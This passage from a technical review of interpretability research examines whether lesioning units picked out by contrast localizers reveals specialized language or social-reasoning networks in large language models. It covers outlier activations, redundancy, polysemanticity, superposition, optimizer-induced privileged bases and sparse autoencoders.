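Both units distinguish sentences from non-words equally well, but only the one whose activation is far from zero gets a high score. Zero ablation also disrupts that unit more, since it moves the activation by 20 standard deviations. The selection step can therefore pick units that the ablation step is bound to damage.

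Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that their localizer picked no consistent units when they labelled the sentences at random, so it does not select the same units whatever the contrast. This test cannot rule out the bias in the table, which arises only when the conditions really differ and determines which of the units that show the difference are selected.

Lesioning randomly chosen units is not a sufficient control either. An outlier usually occupies the same entry of the residual stream in many successive blocks. If one entry is extreme after all 32 blocks of a model, the localizer can select it as 32 separate units. A random 1 per cent of the model's units contains on average 0.32 of these 32, and almost three-quarters of such samples contain none. Random lesions would then look harmless even if the damage from lesioning the selected units had nothing to do with language.

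### Controls that would answer the objection

The most direct control is to ablate random units that match the selected ones in layer, number and typical magnitude. If this does as much damage as ablating the selected units, the localizer has added nothing. Much less damage would mean that magnitude is not the explanation. Mean ablation of the selected units would be a useful second check, because it preserves their constant offset.

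The remaining control is to test lesioned models on tasks other than language. Since a lesioned model may fail any test posed in words, these tasks would need to use very few words, as with "86 + 15 =", sequences of symbols or computer code. In EPFL's *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025), Martin Schrimpf, who led the original study, compared the lesioned models to stroke patients who lose language and little else. He said his group had not tested the models on other tasks, but that a lesioned model "could probably still work well on everything else". In the same article, AlKhamissi estimated that fewer than about 100 units are extremely relevant to language. Such a large effect from so few units would be remarkable in a language network, but it would also be expected if the units were outliers.

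No published study appears to have repeated the sentence lesions with random units matched for magnitude. The closest control is in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for neurons with a different kind of selectivity, namely for one human language. The paper disables such a neuron by replacing its average activation on that language with its average on the others. As a control, it shifts the same number of random neurons from the same layers, each by the same number of its own standard deviations.

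In Llama 3.1 8B, the random shifts had about 1 per cent of the effect of the selected ones. They also damaged the target language and other languages equally (0.013 in both cases), while shifting the selected neurons damaged the other languages by only 0.006. In SmolLM3-3B, the damage to the target language was 1.395 for the selected neurons and 0.010 for the random ones. This is convincing evidence against the worry that any shift of that relative size would break the model. But it doesn't carry over to the sentence localizer, because this intervention kept activations at values typical of real text instead of setting them to zero. Also, shifts matched in standard deviations can still differ in absolute size, which is what affects the rescaling of the stream.

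*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports a less favourable result. The study disturbs units in models that handle images and text, then compares the models' errors with those of people who have aphasia. Disturbing random sets of units reproduced the overall pattern of errors just as well as disturbing the units identified by a localizer. According to the paper, this holds only for the patients taken together, and the two kinds of lesion may still differ for individual patients or conditions. Even so, a resemblance to aphasia is not in itself evidence that the lesion hit a language network.

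### Top, bottom and random units

The researchers who introduced the localizer later tested it more stringently, but for reasoning and theory of mind rather than language. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. As before, the localizers contrasted false beliefs with outdated photographs, and hard sums with easy ones.

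For each localizer, Jamaa and colleagues zeroed the top 1 per cent of residual-stream coordinates, the bottom 1 per cent, or a random 1 per cent, drawn 15 times per model. They tested theory of mind with the stories in ToMi, the more complex narratives in OpenToM and the conversations in FANToM. They tested mathematical reasoning with MATH and two benchmarks that include images, MathVista and MMStar. The models had to write out their choice, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues had compared the probabilities of the possible answers.

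Ablating the top units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than the control lesions on any of the benchmarks. On MATH, ablating the bottom units reduced accuracy significantly more than ablating either the top or the random ones. On all three sets of theory-of-mind stories, ablating the arithmetic localizer's top units caused a larger drop than ablating the theory-of-mind localizer's top units.

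This last result is incompatible with a double dissociation and hard to reconcile with separate networks for reasoning and theory of mind. It may have occurred because the arithmetic contrast selects units that the model needs for demanding tasks in general, or because it selects units whose removal disrupts the model for the reasons Hanna and colleagues give.

The result for the bottom units is harder to interpret. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the units with the lowest activation for a task. But if the ranking is signed, the lowest-ranked units are those that respond more to the control condition, which here is easy sums. A model could plausibly need those units for mathematics.

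Finding no advantage for the top units is also weaker evidence than finding one would be. Each test compared at most 11 models, so it could easily miss a small effect, and averaging over models can hide an effect that only a few of them have. AlKhamissi and colleagues had reported specific effects of theory-of-mind lesions in four of ten models. The selection of units is noisy too, because it relies on ten stories per condition. Jamaa and colleagues therefore recommend broader sets of stimuli, and suggest reading activations inside the blocks as well as at their outputs.

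### A larger test of theory of mind

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used far more stimuli in *On Emergent Social World Models* and obtained a positive result. They asked whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or hints. If it does, ablating units selected for theory of mind should impair both.

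They adapted materials from four brain-imaging studies and had GPT-5 write 100 new stimuli for each condition, 1,400 in all. One set contrasts false beliefs and unfulfilled desires with outdated photographs, physical descriptions and mechanical causes. Another contrasts deceptive and ironic remarks with literal and meaningless ones. A third concerns moral intent. The fourth concerns economic games and is especially well controlled, because its target and control stimuli use the same story. In one example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he ends up with.

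From these sets, Tsvilodub and colleagues built eight localizers. Five compared all target stimuli with all controls. The other three were stricter, scoring each unit by its weakest result across all pairings of a target condition with a control condition. In each of 20 models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, they selected units with a significant difference, up to 1 per cent of the total, and set them to zero. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units with the smallest differences. They then tested each model on 19 to 24 datasets where the intact model beat chance, and on two tests of general language ability, BLiMP and SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

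The table gives their estimates over all models and localizers. Positive values mean a larger loss of accuracy.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind: selected units ablated, against intact model | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Theory of mind: selected units, against control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics: selected units ablated, against intact model | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
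| Pragmatics: selected units, against control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| General language: selected units ablated, against intact model | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Loss in pragmatics, against loss in general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

Zeroing the selected units does more damage than zeroing the control units in both domains, which Jamaa and colleagues had not found. The difference is small, though. The estimates imply that zeroing the least selective units does roughly three-quarters as much damage. If the estimates are in log-odds, as is normal for regressions of this type, a loss of 0.25 would take a model from 70 per cent correct to about 64.5, and a difference of 0.06 would be little more than one percentage point.

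The evidence that the effect is specific to social reasoning is weaker still. The interval for the loss in general language ability is wide enough to include both zero and a loss as large as the one in theory of mind. For the same reason, Tsvilodub and colleagues could not establish that lesioning reduces pragmatic ability more than general language ability.

Results also differed by localizer. Lesioning the selected units did more damage than lesioning the controls only when the localizer was based on beliefs and desires or on economic games. The stimuli about irony and deception, which most closely resemble the pragmatic tasks, did not produce the predicted difference, and Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling.

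Tests on 13 of the models also covered analogical reasoning and entity tracking, which means following which object is in which box. For most localizers, the lesions impaired entity tracking more than any other ability. False-belief stories are often about objects that someone has moved, so the selected units may help the model keep track of things, not specifically of minds. Analogical reasoning suffered less, or in a different way, so the lesions did not simply make the models worse at everything.

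Tsvilodub and colleagues list zero ablation among the limitations of their study. Their control units are also not matched for magnitude, so the study does not rule out the outlier objection either. Still, it uses more stimuli, and more varied ones, than its predecessors, and its mostly modest effects probably reflect the impact of theory-of-mind lesions more accurately than the striking results from single models.

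### Redundancy

Lesions can also make units look less important than they are, because a model can use a feature without needing any particular unit that carries it. Suppose that 100 units each carry the grammatical number of the subject, g, and that a later layer averages them. Ablating one unit reduces the average from g to 0.99g, which has almost no effect. Someone testing the units one at a time would conclude that none of them matters for agreement, although ablating all 100 would abolish agreement.

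Oskin (2026) gives a small example in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, from a trained 125-million-parameter model with an unusual architecture. A quarter of each MLP's parameter budget goes to units that combine two values, A and B, each between 0 and 1. A × B stands for "A and B", and A × (1 − B) stands for "A and not B". Oskin designed the units to be readable, and one in the first layer separates function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo".

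Ablating this unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when probabilities are measured with natural logarithms), which corresponds to a change of about 0.1 per cent in the typical probability of the correct token. Oskin then removed the distinction from the whole layer's output. If d is a direction of length 1 and m is the output vector, the operation is

m′ = m − (m · d)d,

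which deletes whatever m contains along d, however many units contributed to it. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. For a direction associated with sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

The ratios are less impressive than they seem, because removing one random direction out of hundreds does little harm. The finding also comes from a single small model of an uncommon design. But the contrast between the two interventions is what we would expect from redundancy. Oskin concludes that researchers who ablate only single units will systematically underestimate importance.

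Removing several parts together can also reveal redundancy. In Oskin's model, removing the logical units from one layer at a time increased the loss by a total of about 3.5 nats across the 12 layers, while removing them from all layers at once increased it by 5.16 nats. Each layer could evidently compensate partly for the loss of another. But removing an equal number of ordinary MLP neurons, chosen at random in each layer, increased the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the damage was not specific to the logical units.

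If several sets of units carry the same information, ablating the top 1 per cent may do little harm even when the localizer has selected the right kind of unit. This could explain the weak effects that Jamaa and colleagues found, but it does not explain why units from the arithmetic localizer were more important for theory of mind than units selected for theory of mind.

### Selectivity as a guide to importance

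Doubts about selectivity predate large language models. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ablated units in neural networks, mainly image classifiers. A unit's selectivity for one class of image, such as cats, poorly predicted how much the network depended on that unit, and units that were not selective for any class could matter just as much.

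In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training instead of ablating units afterwards, by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized selectivity for single classes. Networks trained to have less selective units classified images about as well as networks trained without this term, and sometimes better, while networks trained to have more selective units did worse. A network can therefore tell classes apart without units that specialize in them. These experiments are a reason for caution about language units, but they don't settle the question, because they tested image classifiers and because selectivity for one class among many is different from a preference for sentences over non-words.

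*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models. The study selected neurons for Chinese and for English and tested ablating them on 44 sentences in each language. When it ranked neurons by an estimate of their effect on the loss, only lesions of the Chinese neurons were reliably selective. When it ranked them by how strongly they responded, lesions of the English neurons became selective in seven of nine models, and lesions of the Chinese neurons were not selective in two. The paper's explanation is that a neuron can be highly active for a language without the model's predictions depending on it.

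## Why one unit can carry several functions

Many units in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. The observation comes from vision models. According to the forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in these models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, and later studies described neurons that fire for unrelated things.

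Single neurons in the brain can also respond to several aspects of a task at once, a property called mixed selectivity. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point to this property as the biological counterpart. Rigotti and colleagues (2013), for example, recorded many such neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques.

Ablating a polysemantic unit can damage every function it contributes to. Whether an experimenter can avoid this depends on why the unit is polysemantic. If the functions lie on perpendicular directions that don't line up with the units, the experimenter can separate them completely by ablating directions instead. But if the model represents more features than it has dimensions, some directions must overlap, and no choice of directions separates all the features completely.

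### Perpendicular directions that miss the units

The two coordinates that held g + s and g − s in the example of agreement and addition are polysemantic for this reason. Call the grammatical quantity a and the arithmetical one b, and divide by √2 so that vectors keep their length:

n₁ = (a + b)/√2 and n₂ = (a − b)/√2.

Apart from the sign of b, this is a rotation by 45 degrees. Later layers can recover both quantities exactly, since a = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and b = (n₁ − n₂)/√2.

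When a = 2 and b = 0, both units have an activation of about 1.41. On a control input with a = b = 0, both are zero, so both look selective for a. When a = 0 and b = 2, the activations are about 1.41 and −1.41, so a localizer that takes absolute values would also count both units as selective for b.

The table shows what later layers would recover after different lesions. The last two lesions each remove a direction, as Oskin did. The direction of a is (1, 1)/√2, and the direction of b is (1, −1)/√2.

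| Lesion | Recovered when a = 2, b = 0 | Recovered when a = 0, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 2 |
| Set n₁ to zero | a = 1, b = −1 | a = −1, b = 1 |
| Set n₂ to zero | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 1 |
| Remove the direction of a | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 2 |
| Remove the direction of b | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 0 |

Setting n₁ to zero on the first input halves the value of a and gives b a false value of −1. Lesioning a single unit can therefore weaken one function and feed wrong information into another. Removing the direction that represents a does not introduce this error.

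The example also shows why shared units are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The localizer would select the same units for a and b, even though the two functions are completely separable. The overlap that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found between types of grammatical agreement could in principle arise this way, if the directions for different types are perpendicular but have their largest weights on the same coordinates. Comparing the directions themselves would determine whether this is the case.

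### More features than dimensions

A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions. If a model represents a third feature there, at least two of the three directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation, called superposition, with a small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it.

Let f be a list of n feature values, most of them zero on any given input. The network stores them in a hidden vector h with d entries, where d is smaller than n:

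h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

Each column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. The network then estimates the features as ReLU(WᵀWf + c), where c is a list of biases and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and c to minimize the average of

‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + c)‖²,

which is the squared error of the reconstruction.

If the directions have length 1, the value that the network reads for feature i, before the bias and the ReLU, is

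fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ).

The sum is the interference from other features. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular.

Take three features in a plane, with directions at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Each pair has an inner product of −1/2, so the reading for the first feature is f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2. Both units are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to f₂ and f₃. With the biases at zero, the network would read the following:

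| Active features | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ = 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| f₁ = f₂ = 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| f₁ = f₂ = f₃ = 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the reconstruction is perfect, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. With two, the network outputs the right features at half their strength. With all three, the hidden vector is zero, so the features are lost.

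*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss by treating the three directions as red, green and blue. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) then has the same hidden vector as a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no later layer could distinguish them. If at most two of the three colours are ever present, each hidden vector corresponds to only one mixture.

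Superposition is therefore tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Suppose that each of the three features is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Only about 1 per cent of the inputs that activate any feature would then activate more than one. If each feature were active on half of inputs, the figure would be 57 per cent.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when sharing a dimension reduces error. Suppose two features, each 0 or 1, share one unit, h = f₁ − f₂. A network can read f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), which is correct unless both features are active. If each is independently active with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². If the unit instead represents only f₁, and f₂ is always read as zero, the expected squared error is p. Sharing therefore gives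 a lower error when p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is 50 times smaller.

This example shows that a linear probe can perform poorly even when a feature is present. Interpretability researchers often use these probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to predict some property of the input. In the shared unit, the best linear probe explains only half of the variance in f₁, however rare the features are, while the ReLU reading explains about 99 per cent at p = 0.01.

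Overlaps can be much smaller in wide layers. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

With 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, this overlap is about 0.015. Suppose that every pair of directions overlaps by this much, with random signs. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with a given feature is typically about 0.1. If all the others are active, it is about 3, or three times the signal. A ReLU alone would not remove positive interference, but a small negative bias helps. With a bias of −0.2, an interference of 0.1 becomes −0.1, which the ReLU sets to zero, while an active feature's reading falls from 1 to 0.8.

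Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many features can be active before this scheme fails. They assume that each feature is either present or absent, and that the network only has to identify which ones are present. With suitable directions, the scheme works for every combination of up to roughly √d active features, and for most random combinations of up to roughly d/log n. For the layer just described, these limits are 64 and about 390, ignoring constant factors. Shi and colleagues add in their survey that the limit depends heavily on the decoder. A single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to k² to recover every combination of k active features, whereas a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs only roughly k dimensions, up to a logarithmic factor.

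Under superposition, a lesion that removes one feature can also weaken others, even when the experimenter has chosen exactly the right direction. In the plane with three features, suppose that only f₂ is active and the experimenter removes the direction w₁. The hidden vector changes from (−1/2, √3/2) to (0, √3/2), and the reading for f₂ falls from 1 to 0.75. In the layer with 4,096 dimensions, removing a single direction would reduce another feature's reading by only about 0.02 per cent. But a function like arithmetic may depend on many features, and removing a subspace of 1,000 dimensions would reduce the reading along a typical unrelated direction by about a quarter (1,000/4,096).

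### Polysemantic units as evidence of superposition

Polysemantic units do not necessarily indicate superposition, although researchers often treat them as a sign of it. In the rotation example, both units were polysemantic even though there were only two features in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore adopt a definition of superposition based on directions instead of units. It requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance. A rotation changes what each unit responds to but not the angles between directions, so it cannot create or remove superposition.

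The definition is easy to apply to a toy model because the researcher specifies the features. In a language model, nobody has a complete list of the features, so researchers have to estimate their directions, for example with a sparse autoencoder. Any estimate of how much superposition the model contains therefore depends on how accurately the method finds those directions.

A unit may also carry several functions for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions or a simple rotation. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features. Their own study examines whether a neuron that seems to respond to two unrelated concepts is just responding to a word they share.

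### Shared word forms

A neuron may look polysemantic simply because it responds to a word with several meanings, such as "bank", which can mean a lender or the side of a river. To estimate how common this is, Ait Hou and Hwa compared pairs of sentences in four conditions, with target words that were the same or different and had the same or different meanings. They used 407 English nouns and verbs with at least two clearly distinct meanings, and took the sentences from a corpus in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of MLP neuron activations at the two target words.

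In all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, for example, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa express the gap as a ratio,

R = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither),

where the four terms are the average similarities when the sentences share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. A positive R means that sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

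This pattern is not surprising, because a model receives the word itself as input and has to work out its meaning from the context. In GPT-2, R is already 0.71 in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first block, so most of the effect in the first layer could come directly from the input. But R remains positive in every layer, and a researcher who counts the meanings a neuron responds to would mistake some of this effect for superposition.

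Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not remove the problem. In GPT-2, 18 to 32 per cent of the SAE features that were active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both meanings. In Pythia-410M, 19 to 36 per cent did. Quadrupling the number of features in the dictionary made little difference in GPT-2. Ait Hou and Hwa infer that such features represent a word form rather than a concept, but this doesn't fit their main example well, because that feature responds to too many words to identify any one of them. It is active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs and fails to distinguish the meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick".

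The study also used mean ablation to test whether neurons that distinguish two meanings of a word matter for those meanings. In GPT-2, ablating neurons selective for one meaning raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. For neurons selective for the other meaning, the corresponding changes were 0.55 and −0.10. Ablating random neurons changed perplexity by −0.64 and −0.32, so only the 2.62 increase is clearly larger than the noise.

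Shared word forms explain only part of polysemanticity. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for shared word forms, 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the GPT-2 neurons it had flagged no longer counted as polysemantic, which they consider a conservative estimate. In a search for specialization, a neuron that responds to "table" in both a recipe and a statistics problem may appear to serve two functions when it is responding to one word.

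### Why MLP neurons have a claim to meaning

Even if features can lie along any direction, single units are worth studying when the model has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture or training favours a particular set of coordinates. MLP neurons form such a basis because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

Rotating the neurons of a trained model generally changes the function it computes, because the nonlinearity has a different effect in the rotated coordinates. For example, applying a ReLU to the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

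The ReLU also makes training more likely to align features with neurons. In the toy model, it removed interference by setting small or negative readings to zero, which worked because each feature had its own reading. A neuron can filter out interference in the same way if it responds to one feature, but not if several features share it equally. This alignment isn't guaranteed, and superposition works against it when there are many features to represent.

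Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units with which Llama 3.1 8B could still match verbs to their subjects. The sets they found among MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than those among the coordinates of the MLP output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. They suggest this is because the neurons have a privileged basis and the output coordinates don't. That explanation is plausible but unproven, since there are also several times as many neurons as output coordinates.

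### The weaker claim of residual-stream coordinates

No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream itself. Attention and MLP layers read from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and they write to it in the same way. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why its coordinates should therefore be arbitrary. Suppose that a layer reads the stream x as Ax. If we replace x with a rotated version Rx, and A with ARᵀ, the layer receives

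(ARᵀ)(Rx) = Ax,

because a rotation followed by its inverse changes nothing. If we also rotate everything that the layers write to the stream, the model computes exactly the same function with completely different coordinates. The architecture gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to another.

Yet trained models do have unusual coordinates, the outliers that complicate lesion studies. If the coordinates were arbitrary, a large activation along some direction would normally spread over all of them. Elhage and colleagues measured the departure from this expectation with kurtosis, which is large when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A stream with one entry of 100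 and 4,095 entries of magnitude 1 has a kurtosis of about 2,060.

In their model, which had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in the stream, the kurtosis was far above 3. When they applied a random rotation to the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3. They then tested several explanations:

- **Normalization.** The usual rescaling step before each layer treats coordinates slightly differently. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that gives the same result in any rotated coordinates, but the extreme values remained.
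- **Numerical precision.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the whole trained model barely changed its loss.
- **Rotations during training.** They trained a model in which a fixed random rotation separated the coordinates of the stream from those in which the layers compute. It learned just as well. The extreme values disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates that the layers used. When every layer had its own rotation, they almost disappeared there too.

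By elimination, they suspected Adam, the optimizer, but did not claim to have proved it. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, whichever coordinates are used. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1), gradient descent steps in the direction (1, 0.1), whereas Adam's first step is in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis, Adam's first step follows the gradient exactly. Adam's training path therefore depends on the coordinates.

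Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, argues that Adam depends on the choice of coordinates because it squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries before a rotation gives a different result from squaring them afterwards. Reordering the coordinates or reversing their signs doesn't affect Adam, but rotations in general do. Singh trained copies of a transformer that computed the same function at the start but used rotated coordinates inside each attention head. The copies remained equivalent under plain gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine where the heads attend differed by 56 per cent.

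Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the effect directly on the residual stream. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, until both versions reached the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. This is strong evidence that Adam causes outliers in a small model. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps, so the experiment would be hard to repeat at a larger scale.

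Other experiments support the same explanation. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) modifies Adam to compute its updates in randomly rotated coordinates, which brings kurtosis close to 3 with no loss of performance. Singh shows that rotations of this kind do not affect Muon, a newer optimizer, and in *Beyond Outliers* (2025) Muon consistently produced the smallest outliers of the optimizers compared. The preferred coordinates may be more than a side effect, however. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues found that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space, although some structured rotations did no harm or even helped.

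### How well the coordinates line up with features

High kurtosis shows that a few coordinates are unusual, but not that coordinates carry anything meaningful. De Varda and colleagues tested whether they do in 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They excluded the tokens with extreme activations, which had inflated their results.

De Varda and colleagues matched single residual-stream coordinates with single targets. A target could be a coordinate in another model, the activity of a voxel in the human language network, or a linguistic property such as whether a sentence is grammatical. For each target, they found the coordinate that correlated best with it on one set of inputs, then measured the correlation on another set. They repeated this after randomly rotating the model's activations. A rotation preserves all distances between activation vectors, so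 any change in the result must come from the choice of coordinates.

| Target | Correlation with the model's own coordinates | Correlation after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of other models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain activity, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain activity, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. In both experiments, all 12 models predicted brain activity better in their own coordinates. For linguistic properties, the advantage over a random rotation ranged from 0.018 for grammaticality to 0.054 for ratings of how people perceive what a word refers to.

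The models' own coordinates were still far from ideal. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it did better than the original coordinates for every model and target. They call the original coordinates "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor fully aligned with features.

A single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks worked about as well as a separate rotation for each task. A rotation can therefore correct much of the misalignment for these properties. This doesn't show that the models lack superposition, because 16 tasks can fit without overlap in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

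The preference for particular coordinates develops mainly in training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. The advantage over rotated coordinates was 0.003 at the start of training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the end. Adam may again be responsible. It separately adjusts each weight through which an MLP neuron writes to the residual stream, so a coordinate may come to receive most of its input from a few neurons and respond to the same things they do. De Varda and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not tested it.

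### Consequences for the localizer

The localizer of AlKhamissi and colleagues ranks residual-stream coordinates, so it relies on the weaker of the two privileged bases. Some of its results would occur even without a privileged basis. Suppose sentences and non-words differ along a random direction in a stream with 4,096 equally noisy coordinates. The direction's entries vary in size, and the largest 1 per cent, or 41 coordinates, account for about 8 per cent of its squared length. Given enough stimuli, a localizer would select largely these same coordinates every time.

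The reproducible selections of Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore do not show that single coordinates have a special role in grammar. In the example, ablating the 41 coordinates would also leave 92 per cent of the difference between sentences and non-words in place at that point in the model. A weak effect could then mean that the function lies along a direction that the ablation left mostly intact.

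A direct control would be to rotate the stream at random, run the same localizer on the rotated coordinates and ablate the same number of them. If this did as much damage as ablating the original coordinates, the experiment would give no reason to consider the original coordinates more specialized than the rotated ones. If it did less damage, specialization might still not be the cause, because rotation also spreads outliers across coordinates. An outlier of 100 contributes only about 1.6 to a typical rotated coordinate. The experimenter would have to exclude outliers from the original selection before attributing the difference to specialization.

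The optimizer should also matter. If residual-stream coordinates are meaningful because of Adam, localizers that rank them should work less well in models trained with Muon. MLP neurons should be less affected, because the reason for treating them as units comes from the architecture.

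## Finding specialization with sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way to learn a model's feature directions from its activations when those directions do not line up with single units. Ideally, one learned direction would respond to Korean text and another to addition, even if every unit responded to both.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic. For a vector x, the encoder first computes an activation for each of F features:

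fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ).

The decoder then reconstructs the vector as

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F.

The vector eᵢ determines which inputs switch feature i on. The bias bᵢ sets how closely an input has to match, and the ReLU sets weaker matches to exactly zero. When a feature is on, the decoder adds its direction dᵢ, scaled by fᵢ. The vector c is the same for every input.

Training adjusts all of these to minimize the average of

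‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The sum penalizes feature activity so that the SAE reconstructs each vector from few features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

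The penalty also makes the activations too small. Suppose x contains a single feature of strength s along a direction of length 1. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates the feature by λ/2, and misses it altogether if s is smaller than that. Other designs avoid this problem. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

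Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

### Features compared with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

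An SAE would be of little use if its features merely reproduced the model's neurons, so Templeton and colleagues correlated a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary with every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it explained at most 9 per cent of the feature's variance. The features did not correlate strongly with single residual-stream coordinates either.

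A neuron can respond to a feature even when the correlation between them is low. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 1,000, and a neuron fires on all of those tokens but also on 2 per cent of the others. Their correlation is only about 0.22. The result therefore fits the idea that neurons are polysemantic, but does not show that they lack the information.

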